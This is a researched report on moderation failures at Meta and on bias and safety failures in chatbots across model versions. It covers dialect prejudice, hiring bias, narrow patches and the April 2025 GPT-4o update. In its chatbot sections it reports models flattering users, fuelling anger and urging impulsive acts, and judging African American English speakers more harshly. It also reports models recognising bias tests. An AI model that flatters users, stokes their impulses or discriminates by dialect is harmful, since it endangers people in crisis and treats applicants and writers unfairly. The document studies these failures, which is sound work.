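### Test advertisements in Burmese, Amharic and Swahili

In 2018, United Nations investigators found that Facebook posts had played a "determining role" in the genocide of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in Myanmar. Facebook admitted that it "can and should do more" and said it would invest in stopping hate speech there, according to Progressive Voice's *Facebook approves adverts containing hate speech inciting violence and genocide* (2022).

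In March 2022, the campaign group Global Witness tested Facebook's moderation by submitting eight advertisements in Burmese, and Facebook approved them all. Each contained a different example of real hate speech against the Rohingya, copied from a United Nations report, according to The Diplomat (2022). Facebook could have run the same phrases through its own software at any time. The company replied that it had added Burmese speakers and language technology, according to *Report says Facebook failing to detect calls to violence against Rohingya* (Milko and Ortutay, 2022).

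In June 2022, Global Witness repeated the test in Ethiopia, which was then in a civil war. According to the group, Facebook had said that it employed more Amharic speakers there, had technology to identify Amharic hate speech automatically, and was making "industry-leading" efforts. Facebook approved all 12 advertisements that the group submitted, which called for the murder of people from the country's three main ethnic groups. Meta said that it should not have approved them and pointed to its work on Amharic, according to PBS. A week later, Global Witness submitted two more advertisements in Amharic and reported that Facebook was still approving such material.

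A third test followed in Kenya in July 2022, this time with the legal campaign group Foxglove. The advertisements referred to beheadings and rape, and Facebook failed to stop violent hate speech in both English and Swahili, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022). Meta has ample English training data, so a shortage of data can't explain the English failures. Its checks on advertisements were probably weak in every language.

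These tests are small. A system that blocks up to about 30% of such advertisements could plausibly approve eight out of eight, and one that blocks up to about a fifth could plausibly approve 14 out of 14. The tests also cover only the check before publication. Meta says it can review advertisements again once they are running, but Global Witness withdrew its own before they ran. Ordinary posts go through a different process and may be moderated better or worse.

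Meta's replies listed additions such as staff and software, but the tests measured whether hate speech got through. Hate speech in Burmese still got through about four years after the company promised to do more. We don't know what has happened in these languages since 2022, and finding out would require repeating the tests, which would be cheap to run.

### Arabic and Hebrew

Widely used languages can also be badly served. Arabic was the third most common language on Facebook when Israel Hayom (2021) reported on the company's internal documents. According to that report, some users in the region had started evading the filters by writing in a centuries-old form of the script, without the dots that distinguish similar letters. This helps people whose harmless posts would otherwise be removed, but it works equally well for hate speech.

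In May 2021, during fighting between Israel and Hamas, Palestinians complained that Meta was removing their posts. The Oversight Board, a body that Meta created to review its moderation decisions, called for an independent check for bias. Meta commissioned the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR) to do it, and BSR published its findings in September 2022.

BSR found that Meta had wrongly removed more content in Arabic than in Hebrew, relative to the number of speakers. Meta left up more rule-breaking content in Hebrew than in Arabic. It had a classifier for "hostile speech" in Arabic but none in Hebrew, and it had lost Hebrew-speaking moderators in the weeks before the fighting. However, Meta made both kinds of error in both languages, and it also missed incitement against Israelis and Jews.

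BSR thought the Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for other dialects, because the dialect is less common and reviewers who did not understand it had probably mislabelled some of the training examples. (Perspective had a similar problem with African American English.) Some errors did not involve classifiers. For example, a worker copying names from a US government list of banned organisations blocked the hashtag #AlAqsa, which people were using to post about one of Islam's holiest mosques.

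The review gives no error rates. BSR considered Meta's data too poor to publish in detail, and nobody knew how many posts in each language broke the rules. US law on terrorist organisations also accounts for part of the difference, because it affects what Palestinians may say about Hamas, which governed Gaza. The direction of the disparity is fairly clear, but there is no baseline for measuring any repair.

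BSR made 21 recommendations. The table shows what became of them, according to the progress reports of Meta (2023), Meta (2024) and Meta (2025).

| Status according to Meta | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Already done by September 2022 | Approval by Meta's own staff of words for block lists; quality checks on those lists; accuracy checks on Arabic enforcement of the policy on dangerous organisations; a system for gauging both kinds of error in a crisis |
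| Done by the 2023 report | A Hebrew classifier; a study of whether to build a classifier for Arabic dialects; a review of the ban on praising dangerous organisations; clearer notice of penalties; a public explanation of duties under US terrorism law |
| Done by the 2024 report | Staffing plans for Arabic and Hebrew; penalties in proportion to the offence; a policy review on glorifying violence; a review of bans on praising dead historical figures; storage of content that victims may need as evidence |
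| Done by the 2025 report | Sending Arabic posts to reviewers who know the dialect; more capacity for urgent reports from outside groups |
| Still in progress in 2025 | Publishing the number of government requests to remove legal content |
| Not pursued | More specific reasons for penalties; publication of moderators' internal guidance; counts of hate speech by target group; funding for research on counterterrorism law |

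In its final report, Meta writes that it "fully implemented" 16 of BSR's 21 recommendations. But Meta counts partial implementation as complete, and the 16 include three recommendations it had promised to implement only in part and four it considered itself to be following already. Much of this work was still worthwhile, since BSR had asked for policy changes as well as better software. The progress reports show that Meta took action, but they give no error rates for Arabic or Hebrew before or after the changes.

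### The Hebrew classifier in use

Sissons (2022) wrote in *An Independent Due Diligence Exercise into Meta's Human Rights Impact* that Meta had launched a Hebrew classifier by September 2022 and believed it would "significantly improve" its ability to handle surges of hostile posts. A year later, Meta marked the recommendation complete. 7amleh (2023), a Palestinian digital rights group, welcomed the classifier.

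Within weeks, Hamas attacked Israel and the war in Gaza began. According to the Middle East Institute, Meta then admitted internally that it had not been using the classifier on Instagram comments, because it had too little data. The classifier existed, as the newer face-matching algorithm did for the British police, but Meta was not using it everywhere people needed it.

In November 2023, 7amleh tested Meta's checks on ads by submitting 19 in Hebrew, including calls to wipe out Gaza's women, children and elderly people, and then the same 19 in Arabic. Meta approved all of them within an hour, according to 7amleh's *Meta Should Stop Profiting from Hate* (2023). The Intercept's *Facebook Approved an Israeli Ad Calling for Assassination of Pro-Palestine Activist* (2023) quoted a Meta spokesperson who called the approvals mistakes and said that "both machines and people make mistakes". Meta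 rejected the Hebrew ads after the reporters asked about them, but the Arabic versions were still approved when the article appeared.

The result is strong evidence that the advertising check did not work, but weaker evidence of a problem with the classifier. Meta did not tell The Intercept whether the classifier was at fault, and it may not have used the classifier on advertisements. The Arabic advertisements were approved even though Meta had long had an Arabic classifier, which suggests that it did not.

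Most later evidence comes from the same group, 7amleh. Its *Meta's Role in Amplifying Harmful Content Against Palestinians During Genocide in Gaza* (2025) reports that Meta again approved violent advertisements in a 2025 experiment. Searching by hand, the group also found more than 2,000 harmful items on Meta's platforms between October 2023 and May 2025. 7amleh is an advocacy group that was looking for such items, and its count does not measure what share of hateful Hebrew posts Meta caught.

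Meta may not know that share either. Internal documents showed that it had no "policy precision" measure for Hebrew, according to *Israel/OPT*, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's summary of a newspaper investigation. Meta replied that it had several ways of measuring accuracy in Hebrew, including checks by Hebrew-speaking reviewers.

### Arabic dialects and a lower threshold

Meta took longer to act on BSR's concerns about Arabic dialects. In 2023, it decided to add software that recognises dialects, and in November 2024 it launched a system that sends posts to the moderators most likely to understand them. The launch came 26 months after BSR's report and three and a half years after the events that prompted the report. Meta says it expects the system to reduce errors but doesn't report whether it has.

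In the meantime, Meta made wrong removals in Arabic more likely. In October 2023, The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had lowered its software's threshold for suppressing Arabic content from 80% to 25% confidence, according to The Intercept. If those confidence scores were accurate, a post that just reached the new threshold had a 75% chance of following the rules. The chance could be higher if the classifier was less accurate, as BSR thought was probably the case for Palestinian Arabic.

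A lower threshold is a defensible emergency measure when calls for violence are spreading quickly. But it largely harmed the people BSR had found Meta was already silencing by mistake. The following month, Meta approved 7amleh's violent Arabic advertisements, so it was both wrongly silencing Arabic speakers and allowing violent content in Arabic.

Human Rights Watch asked users for evidence of censorship during the war. Instagram flagged the request as spam, and dozens of users reported that they could not repost, like or comment on it. Instagram also removed comments that gave the organisation's email address. Human Rights Watch traced the wrong removals to four causes, chiefly Meta's broad ban on "praise" and "support" of dangerous organisations. No classifier could fix that ban, because a more accurate one would only enforce a bad rule more thoroughly. Meta narrowed the rule in 2024, replacing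 "praise" with "glorification" and allowing more political discussion. In October 2024, civil society groups still called Meta's response to BSR insufficient, in a letter that ARTICLE 19's *Israel and Palestine* (2024) reproduces.

### Breast cancer pictures

Meta's record on breast cancer pictures is a useful comparison because the failure was narrow and Meta already had rules for what the software should do. Facebook and Instagram ban most pictures of uncovered female nipples but allow them for purposes such as breast cancer awareness.

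The software has often failed to apply the exception. In October 2016, Facebook rejected a Swedish Cancer Society video that showed animated women with circles for breasts. Abrams reported in Time that Facebook apologised and approved the video. In October 2020, Instagram's software removed a Brazilian user's post showing symptoms of breast cancer. The user appealed, but Facebook restored the post only in December, after the Oversight Board had taken up the case and the awareness campaign had ended.

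The Oversight Board overturned the removal on 28 January 2021. Its *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity* said the software had not recognised the words "breast cancer", which appeared in the picture in Portuguese. Four weeks later, Meta disputed this in its *Case on breast cancer symptoms and nudity*. The company said its software took account of text in pictures but could not let through everything that mentioned breast cancer, because people also used those words to disguise forbidden pictures. Meta said the main difficulty was that breast cancer posts were much rarer than posts that broke the nudity rules, so the software had fewer examples to learn from.

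Meta said it usually introduces automatic removal only once the software is at least as accurate as human reviewers, but average accuracy across all nudity can hide errors on rare cases such as breast cancer posts.

The Board had named a specific failure, Facebook had to respond publicly, and a team was responsible for the change. In July 2021, less than six months after the decision, that team improved Instagram's detection of breast cancer context. In one 30-day period in early 2023, the change helped send 2,500 posts to human reviewers instead of having them removed automatically, according to Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer*. Meta told the Board that the number was 1,000 for a slightly later period of about four weeks.

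Either figure would be a real gain for the people who wrote the posts. But Meta does not say how many of those posts the reviewers left up, or how many breast cancer posts the software still removed. The change could have fixed most of the problem or very little of it, depending on whether the software wrongly removed another 500 posts a month or another 25,000.

Outside evidence shows that the failure persisted. Lisa Lundy told Coda Story that her company, which sells breast health products, had scores of advertisements and posts rejected after it joined Instagram in June 2022. One rejected advertisement showed two squashes hanging side by side. Advertisements have their own rules, so not all of these rejections are relevant to the 2021 change.

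In October and November 2024, Meta removed 15 breast cancer posts by users in 11 countries, nine of them on Instagram. Six had drawings of symptoms, five showed mastectomy scars and nipple tattoos, and four had photographs with personal stories. Meta restored all 15 only after the Oversight Board asked about them, according to the Board's *Breast Cancer Awareness Content* (2025). These posts show that the error still happened more than three years after the change and eight years after the Swedish video, but they can't show how common it was.

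The Board considers its recommendation on detection implemented, but it was less satisfied with Meta's response to two others. It had asked Meta to let users appeal automatic nudity removals to a person, and Meta declined, saying that reviewers already handled most appeals. It had also asked Meta to continuously check a representative sample of automatic removals, and the Board says Meta never addressed this request.

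Appeals reveal errors that Meta would otherwise miss. In the first quarter of 2020, Instagram restored 108,300 posts it had removed for nudity. In the second quarter, when the pandemic left users unable to appeal, it restored 3,300. InternetLab (2021), a Brazilian research centre, inferred that about 100,000 wrongly removed posts had probably stayed down. The number of removals may also have changed, but hardly enough to explain the 97% fall in restorations.

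The representative sample the Board wanted would have contained very few breast cancer posts. Meta could estimate the share of wrong removals among removed posts that mention breast cancer to within about six percentage points by checking 300 of them.

### Fewer automatic removals since January 2025

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would keep using software to find the most serious violations, such as terrorism and child sexual exploitation, but would act on less serious ones only after a user reported them. It would also require a higher level of confidence before the software removed content. Meta said the changes were meant to reduce mistakes.

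Waiting for user reports on lesser violations probably reduces wrong removals, and speakers of the languages with the worst classifiers may gain the most. In the example at the start, switching off the weak classifier would save about 5,000 harmless posts from removal but leave 600 more hateful ones up until somebody reported them. Switching off the good classifier would save only 1,000 harmless posts and leave 900 more hateful ones up. For lesser violations in a badly served dialect, waiting for reports may therefore be better than relying on a weak classifier.

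Under Meta's new policy, action against hate speech depends on reports. The targets have to see the hate speech, be willing to report it and reach a reviewer who understands it. This is more likely where Meta employs reviewers who speak the language, so the policy makes staffing more important. Meta says it has improved the channel through which selected civil society groups report urgent problems and that it now responds faster, but it gives no response times.

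Ynet News' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* describes a study that found a large increase in abuse after Meta cut moderation. Meta questioned the conclusions and said it would need to review the research in detail. Many of the offensive comments the study cited reportedly disappeared shortly before it was published. Visible abuse can also increase because people are writing more of it, so the study alone can't establish how much the policy contributed.

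Meta could find out which groups the change has harmed if it counted hate speech by target, as BSR had recommended. Meta agreed in 2022 that this would be worthwhile, but in December 2025 it reported that it would take no further action, citing limited resources and the priority of wider policy changes.

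## Chatbots: bias by dialect, group and language across model versions

When a chatbot fails one group of users, its developer can patch the fault or hope that the next model won't have it. New models arrive often and are usually better at most tasks, so chatbots are another test of whether general improvement repairs failures that affect small groups. Prejudice against African American English has lasted through several generations of models, but a hiring preference for white applicants has disappeared and often reversed.

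### The same message in two dialects

*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models judge people by their dialect. The researchers took 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up", translated as "I am so happy when I wake up". They put each version into an unfinished sentence, such as "A person who says ... tends to be", and compared the probabilities that a model gave to words such as "intelligent" and "lazy". Neither version mentioned race. They also ran the test on unrelated tweets in the two dialects, which is more realistic but mixes the effect of dialect with that of topic.

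The study covered 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. When the researchers asked openly about African Americans, GPT-4's top words included "passionate", "intelligent" and "brilliant". For speakers of the dialect, its top words were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". Across the models, the words for dialect speakers were more negative than the stereotypes Americans reported in a 1933 study.

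Hofmann and colleagues then asked for decisions:

- **Jobs:** The models linked the dialect with work such as cook, soldier and guard, and standard English with psychologist, professor and economist.
- **Guilt:** When the only evidence was something the defendant had written, the models chose conviction in 68.7% of cases for African American English and 62.1% for standard English.
- **Sentence:** For a person who had committed first-degree murder, they chose death over life in 27.7% and 22.8% of cases.

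These averages include small, old models and combine the translated tweets with the unrelated ones, and no court would decide a case on one tweet. But dialect speakers were more likely to be convicted with every model tested, and more likely to be sentenced to death with every model except T5, an older one.

Larger models predicted text in the dialect better, so they had evidently learned more about it. They showed less open prejudice against African Americans but more prejudice against the dialect. Training with human feedback, in which the developer trains a model towards answers that people rate highly, didn't reduce prejudice against the dialect either. The table shows how favourable each model's top five words were, on a scale from −2 to 2.

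| What the researchers asked about | GPT-3, without human feedback | GPT-3.5, with human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| African Americans, named openly | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Speakers of the dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The small improvement for dialect speakers could easily be chance. *Nature* published the study, *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, in August 2024. Co-author Sharese King said "we don't have a solution yet", according to UChicago News' *AI is biased against speakers of African American English, study finds*.

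### Newer models still mark the dialect down

Between January and March 2026, *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models answered yes-or-no questions about 35 short texts, each written in both dialects. Every model was less likely to call the African American English version professional, by 77 percentage points on average, and less likely to call its writer hireable, by 31 points on average. All but one were more likely to call that version toxic, as Perspective had been.

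The 77-point gap partly reflects formality, since a reader might fairly call "gon'" informal in either dialect. The gap in hireability and the 18-point gap in whether the models called the writer intelligent are harder to excuse. Real writers may face smaller gaps than these, because Törnberg built the texts from a list of dialect features, and Hofmann and colleagues found that more features produce stronger stereotypes.

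*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) reused the original 2,019 pairs of tweets and had Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4 rate each tweet on 12 traits, such as politeness and laziness. All three models rated the dialect versions worse on nearly every trait. The bias generally grew when a model was given both versions together, as it might be when ranking job applicants. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect was 52% larger.

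Hofmann's main result therefore still holds. It is less clear that models behave better when the group is named. Kondapally and colleagues found that labelling a tweet as African American English often made the bias worse, and *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) reports the same for German dialects. These results don't directly contradict Hofmann's, because Hofmann and colleagues named African Americans, not their dialect. Developers may have trained models to describe a group favourably without changing how the models respond to the name of its dialect. In the German study, the larger model was more biased in all 22 significant comparisons of decisions based on dialect text.

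Training aimed directly at the problem has had mixed results. Kondapally and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 to give both versions of a tweet the same score. The gap between the two scores shrank for about half the traits and grew for others, including aggression and rudeness.

The training data is probably part of the cause. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) summarises research showing that African American English makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training collections. Reward models, which score answers during feedback training, also tend to give mainstream English higher scores. Feedback training reduced open racism, but it may be reinforcing prejudice against the dialect.

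Publicity and general improvements in the models had not fixed dialect prejudice when Törnberg finished testing, about two years after it became public knowledge. Several of the 19 models were released well after the *Nature* article.

Models show a similar split between open and hidden bias outside dialect. Li, Shirado and Das (2025), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, directly asked models from GPT-3 to GPT-4o which group was most likely to do something, such as evacuate before a flood. They then had each model invent characters from different groups and decide what each character would do. The more advanced models gave less biased direct answers, but their characters' choices differed more by group. Some of those differences match real ones between groups, though the models exaggerated them.

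### People who write English less well

Haq and Saldías also describe an earlier study in which researchers gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 a short biography of the user, followed by multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. All three models were less accurate when the biography described someone with weaker English, less education or a home outside the United States. The models also withheld information from these users more often and were more likely to be condescending. The questions were the same for everyone, so their difficulty can't explain the difference.

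Those users described themselves, whereas most people reveal their background only through how they write. The questions were all in English, so the results can't show how well a chatbot answers in Amharic or Burmese. To find out whether such language gaps are closing, testers would have to ask successive models the same questions in each language, have native speakers grade the answers, and score each language separately.

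### Muslims and violence, from GPT-3 onwards

*Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models* (Abid, Farooqi and Zou, 2021) measured GPT-3's association between Muslims and violence, which OpenAI's developers had already mentioned. GPT-3 continued the phrase "Two Muslims walked into a" 100 times, and 66 of the continuations contained words such as "shooting" or "bomb". When the phrase referred to Christians instead, about 15 did. When asked to complete an analogy with "Muslim", it produced "terrorist" 23% of the time.

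OpenAI then used human ratings to train a less toxic version, InstructGPT. *Debiased Large Language Models Still Associate Muslims with Uniquely Violent Acts* (2022) repeated the test and found violence in about 3% of continuations about Muslims and none about Christians or Hindus. The retest used a stricter definition of violence, but that can hardly explain a fall from 66% to 3%.

Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2023), in *Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models*, also found few violent continuations when prompts used the word "Muslim", but the rate rose several-fold when prompts used common Muslim names instead. The training had apparently reduced violent continuations far more for the word than for the names.

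The improvement for the label didn't fully last either. ChatGPT, the later product, showed a bias many times stronger than InstructGPT's, though still weaker than GPT-3's.

There is little later evidence. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) tested GPT-3.5-turbo on loan applications and found that it slightly favoured Muslim applicants in most comparisons with other religions. That doesn't show that the original failure is gone, since a model could approve a Muslim's loan and still write violent stories about Muslims. In *MIRAGE*, Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) set out to test newer models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, but they label the figures in their main results table "illustrative placeholders", so the paper can't show whether the bias has faded.

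### Hiring preferences that changed direction

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, adapted a classic test of human employers. They gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of job applications, identical except for the name, which was distinctively Black in one and distinctively white in the other. They asked the models whether to invite each applicant to a telephone interview.

GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, invited only the white applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443. Across all pairs, that is a gap of 2.12 percentage points, somewhat more than the 1.6 points a large field experiment found among human recruiters. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Seven clearly favoured Black names, four showed no significant gap, and two showed small preferences for Black names that could be due to chance, given how many models the researchers tested. The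 table shows successive models from two companies.

| Model | Release | Names favoured | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | White | 2.12 |
| OpenAI GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | Black | 0.61 |
| OpenAI GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | Neither | 0.14, not significant |
| Meta Llama 3.1, small version | July 2024 | Black | 3.01 |
| Meta Llama 3.3, larger version | November 2024 | Neither | 0.16, not significant |

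Gender preferences changed similarly. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while 10 of the 12 later models tested favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) also found a preference for women in five models tested on Japanese applications.

The before-and-after comparison depends on a single 2023 model, so it doesn't show that the whole industry once favoured white men. The later preferences for Black and female applicants are better supported. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) gave models details that a real employer might supply, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, always in favour of Black and female candidates. Telling the models not to discriminate did not remove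 the gap, but adjusting their internal signals reduced it in every scenario tested.

Newer models may be closer to neutral. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on hiring, lending and medical triage. No difference between racial groups was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and the gap in shortlisting between Black and white names was only 0.2 points. But the hiring test used just 12 basic profiles and gave little context. One of the five, Qwen3.5, had favoured Black names by about a point in Gao's audit, so some of the apparent progress may be due to differences between the tests.

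When Vohra and Ravikiran showed the models requests to rank identical applications and asked what the requests were for, the models usually answered that the purpose was to test for bias. The models seldom gave that answer when the applications varied in quality, and the researchers still found no significant racial gap in those rankings.

### Whether a reversed gap is a fix

Given 10,000 pairs of equally qualified applicants, GPT-3.5-turbo would invite about 212 more white people than Black people. Meta's small Llama 3.1 model would invite about 301 more Black people than white people, a larger error in the opposite direction. GPT-5.4-mini's difference would be about 14, which is close enough to zero to count as a repair on this test.

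No employer could rely on a model's modest preference for Black applicants to offset the opposite preference that human recruiters tend to have. One could defend the model's preference on the grounds that the two might roughly cancel out if software chose whom to interview and people chose whom to hire, but the software's preference varies with the model and the instructions, and recruiters' preferences vary too. Gao and colleagues argue that a screener favouring either group fails to treat people equally. A developer that overcorrects has shown that it can change the model's behaviour without showing that it can control it.

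A favourable result on hiring can also hide an unfavourable one on salary. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, had five models estimate salaries for male and female versions of 2,484 résumés. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates, by 1.0% to 2.8% on average, whether it played an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert. Part of the gap came from descriptions the researchers had added, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. When both versions had the same descriptions, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models playing an ordinary recruiter, but in only one playing a senior expert.

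*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that bias also depended on the wording of the job advertisement. Models favoured non-white candidates when an advertisement used inclusive language and marked them down when it stressed cultural fit. The average bias across both kinds of advertisement could be near zero even if a model treated candidates unequally under each.

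All 19 models that Törnberg tested rated people with Black names as more hireable than people with white names, by 3 points on average, but rated writers of African American English as less hireable, by 31 points. Törnberg suggests that developers concentrated on the bias that is easiest to check. Swapping "Emily" for "Lakisha" on a résumé is easy, but few auditors think to rewrite the cover letter in another dialect.

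These studies test general models rather than the products that employers buy. Evidence about those products may come from the courts. According to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that Workday, which sells screening software to most large American companies, must face claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black, female and older applicants.

### Patches that fit one wording

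In January 2026, *The Guardian* reported errors in Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above search results. According to *The Independent*, the summary for "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" gave figures without allowing for the patient's sex, age, ethnicity or nationality. A seriously ill person could mistake a bad result for a normal one and skip further tests. The risk is greatest for patients whose healthy range differs most from the figures shown.

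Google removed the summaries for the reported questions, but small changes in wording, such as "lft reference range" (LFT stands for liver function test), still produced them, as Android Authority reported. Several hours after *The Guardian* published that finding, TechCrunch tried the variations and got no summaries, according to TechBriefly (2026). Google had apparently suppressed the summaries for those wordings too, after reporters named them. Suppressing summaries protected patients quickly but did not repair the feature that produced them.

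Developers make narrow patches because filtering out one request is much quicker than retraining the model. Retraining can also produce a narrow fix if all the new examples resemble the complaint. This may be why InstructGPT gave better answers about "Muslims" but not about people with Muslim names.

Suppose people ask a question in 200 ways, and the reported wording accounts for 5% of requests. A patch for only that wording leaves the old answer in place for the other 95%, but everyone who reads about the failure and tries the reported wording gets the corrected answer. Complaints then stop, and the developer may believe the problem is solved.

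GDELT Project's *How Evolving Guardrails & RLHF Is Creating False Confidence In LLM Safety* describes this pattern from experience. The project, which monitors news around the world, reports biases to AI companies. It found that the companies often fixed the exact problem reported, sometimes within minutes or hours, but that changing a few words would bring the same bias back. Later updates also regularly undid earlier fixes. The account gives no counts, so it can't show how common this is, but it is consistent with the two documented cases.

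A developer can check whether a fix works beyond the examples its engineers saw by collecting 100 ordinary rewordings of the failed request, giving the engineers 50 and testing the system on the other 50.

### Changes under the same name

An update can make a chatbot much worse at a task without warning users. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4's accuracy at telling whether a number was prime fell from 84% to 51%, about the same as guessing, while GPT-3.5 became much better at the task. One reason was that the June version of GPT-4 was less likely to work through a problem step by step when asked. The drop is little evidence of how well today's models do arithmetic.

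Similar changes have continued. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed, though the model name was the same. Customers can often choose a dated version that is supposed to stay fixed, but even those versions may change. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an effect measured in a dated version of GPT-4o in May 2026 that was absent from all eight repeats in June. The researchers blamed an unannounced update, though one small experiment can't rule out other causes.

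A chatbot can answer the same question differently on the same day, so a difference between two dates may not be a real change. In Chen's study, the same version gave inconsistent answers 2.8% or 7.0% of the time. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) had chatbots score political actions repeatedly in the weeks before the November 2026 US elections. After 25 days, most models' scores had moved by about half a point on average, less than the difference between models on the same day.

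An employer that uses a chatbot to screen applicants should therefore repeat its bias test after every known update and at regular intervals in between. About 1,000 pairs of applications would usually be enough to detect a gap as large as GPT-3.5-turbo's. Detecting one as small as GPT-4o-mini's would take about 12,000 pairs, if the two applications received different answers in a similar share of pairs. A company that screens applicants by machine can easily afford the 24,000 short requests this requires.

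## Chatbots: users in a mental health crisis

People in a mental health crisis write a tiny share of the messages that chatbots receive. A bad answer to one of these messages can do far more harm than a biased salary estimate, and the person who gets it may be unable to report it. Almost anyone can go through a crisis, so testers can't sort users into fixed groups and compare error rates, as they do for dialects.

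### Rare messages from a million people

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis (losing touch with reality) or mania (extreme energy and elation). It also estimated that 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users that October, so these are about 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week, with some people counted in both. The numbers would be 350,000 and 750,000 even with the 500 million weekly users that OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* reported that spring.

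The estimates are rough because detectors make mistakes and real cases are rare. If 700 in every million users show signs of psychosis or mania, software that finds 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else would flag 630 real cases and about 500 false ones. It would also miss people whose messages gave no sign.

About one message in 2,000 contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. A failure that occurred in only one in 1,000 of those messages would still happen once in every 2 million messages, which a service of this size handles within minutes. Such failures happen often, but hardly anyone reports them.

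### An update that users liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began returning everyone to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

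User approval helped cause the problem. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scores OpenAI uses in training. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the main score, which had kept flattery in check. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, quoted the company's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

The same signal misled OpenAI when it decided to launch the update. Its standard tests looked good, and the users who tried the update early seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and trusted the users' reaction, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

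A trial of that kind could hardly have revealed harm to people in crisis. OpenAI's estimate implies that about 70 of every 100,000 people in a week-long trial would show signs of psychosis or mania. Even if all 70 disliked the update, overall approval would fall by no more than 0.07 percentage points. Some would probably like it, because a person with a delusion, such as that aircraft are stealing his thoughts, may prefer an answer that agrees with him.

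The harm also happens outside the chat. A user may stop sleeping, break with their family or go into hospital, and OpenAI will see only that they wrote more or less than usual. If a user dies, the usage data look the same as if they had switched to another chatbot.

Users may even object to a protection. In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a system that moved emotional messages from the user's chosen model to one designed to handle them more carefully. Users reacted so strongly that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, published an explanation, which Willison reproduced. Unlike the British police chiefs, who dropped their higher threshold, OpenAI still had its system in place a month later.

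OpenAI's fast withdrawal in April supports its case for iterative deployment. But the flattery affected everyone, so users noticed it within days. Harm to a few people in crisis took much longer to come to public attention.

### When OpenAI could have known

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old American, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after extensive conversations with ChatGPT. The faulty update came out two weeks later, so it can't have contributed to his death. *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"* (Edwards, 2025) reported that Raine's parents had sued OpenAI. On 26 August, after news of the suit broke, the company published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025).

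In that post, OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT's safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". The model might direct someone to a suicide hotline when they first mention suicidal intent, then many messages later give an answer that its training should have prevented. This weakness disproportionately affects people in crisis, since someone who confides in a chatbot for hours is more likely to be in trouble than someone who asks a quick factual question.

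| Date | What happened | Earliest documented sign of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| 24–29 April 2025 | OpenAI released and withdrew the GPT-4o update | Expert testers' unease before the launch |
| 26 August 2025 | OpenAI admitted that safeguards can weaken in long conversations | No date given, but Raine's conversations took place by April |
| 3 October 2025 | OpenAI updated GPT-5 to respond better to people in distress | Early 2023 for self-harm; May 2025 at the latest for emotional dependence |
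| January 2026 | OpenAI began estimating which users are under 18 | August 2025 at the latest, when extra protections applied only to users it knew were minors |
| May 2026 | OpenAI announced notes that carry warning signs from one chat to the next | August 2025, when it was already researching the problem |
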